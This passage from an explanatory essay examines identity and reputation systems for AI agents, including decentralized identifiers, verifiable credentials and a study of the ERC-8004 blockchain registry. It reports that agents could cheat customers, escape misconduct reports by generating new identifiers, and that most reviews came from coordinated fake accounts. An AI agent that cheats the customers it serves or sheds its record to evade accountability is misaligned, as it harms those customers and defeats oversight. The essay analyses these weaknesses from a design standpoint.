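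*The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could instead use their reputation as collateral. This would deter cheating only up to the value of the reputation. In this example, Bob's reputation would still be worth only $99, and he already risks losing it if he gets a bad review.

### Identity and reputation systems for AI agents

Many proposals for AI agents start with decentralized identifiers, permanent names that the holder controls with a cryptographic key. An auditor or former customer can then issue a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that anyone can check the signature without contacting the issuer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that an agent's reputation could be a collection of these credentials.

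A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. The identifiers don't stop agents from changing names either. *The Agent Economy* describes agents that generate their own identifiers as soon as they start running, so a new name is as easy to get as it was for the internet users Friedman and Resnick considered. The proposal includes signed reports of misconduct, but an agent could escape these by generating another identifier. To prevent this, somebody would have to tie each identifier to a person or company that can't easily get another identifier.

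Some public registries are already running. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains (public ledgers that no single organization controls), launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It has one registry for identities and one for customers' reviews. A planned third would hold independent checks of agents' work, some backed by deposits.

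*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all registrations and reviews on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
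| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders, and most reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated groups. The system stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can use another account. Reviewers don't have to prove that they bought anything. They can also rate anything on any scale, so one number may refer to reliability and another to the share of tasks completed. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reviews can't serve as a basis for trust.

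Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but perhaps not by much. If the reviewer and the agent have the same owner, the owner gets the payment back and loses only the transaction fee.

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The registry stores reviews under the agent's number, so someone who buys the identity presumably gets its reputation too, even if they run a different agent under it.

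The registry for independent checks might have made the records more reliable, but it wasn't yet running on any of the three blockchains when the study ended. Things may have improved since. In August 2026, *TessIndex* (2026) argued that none of five existing systems, including ERC-8004 and Fetch.ai, provides a single identity system for agents, tools and services. But the paper was introducing a competing system, which was an incentive to stress the others' shortcomings.

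Xiong and colleagues' figures show that reputations on ERC-8004 are cheap to fake, but they don't measure how often well-rated agents cheat. To measure that, researchers would have to compare agents' ratings with how those agents later treated their customers, and check separately whether the ratings still predicted this treatment when orders became larger.
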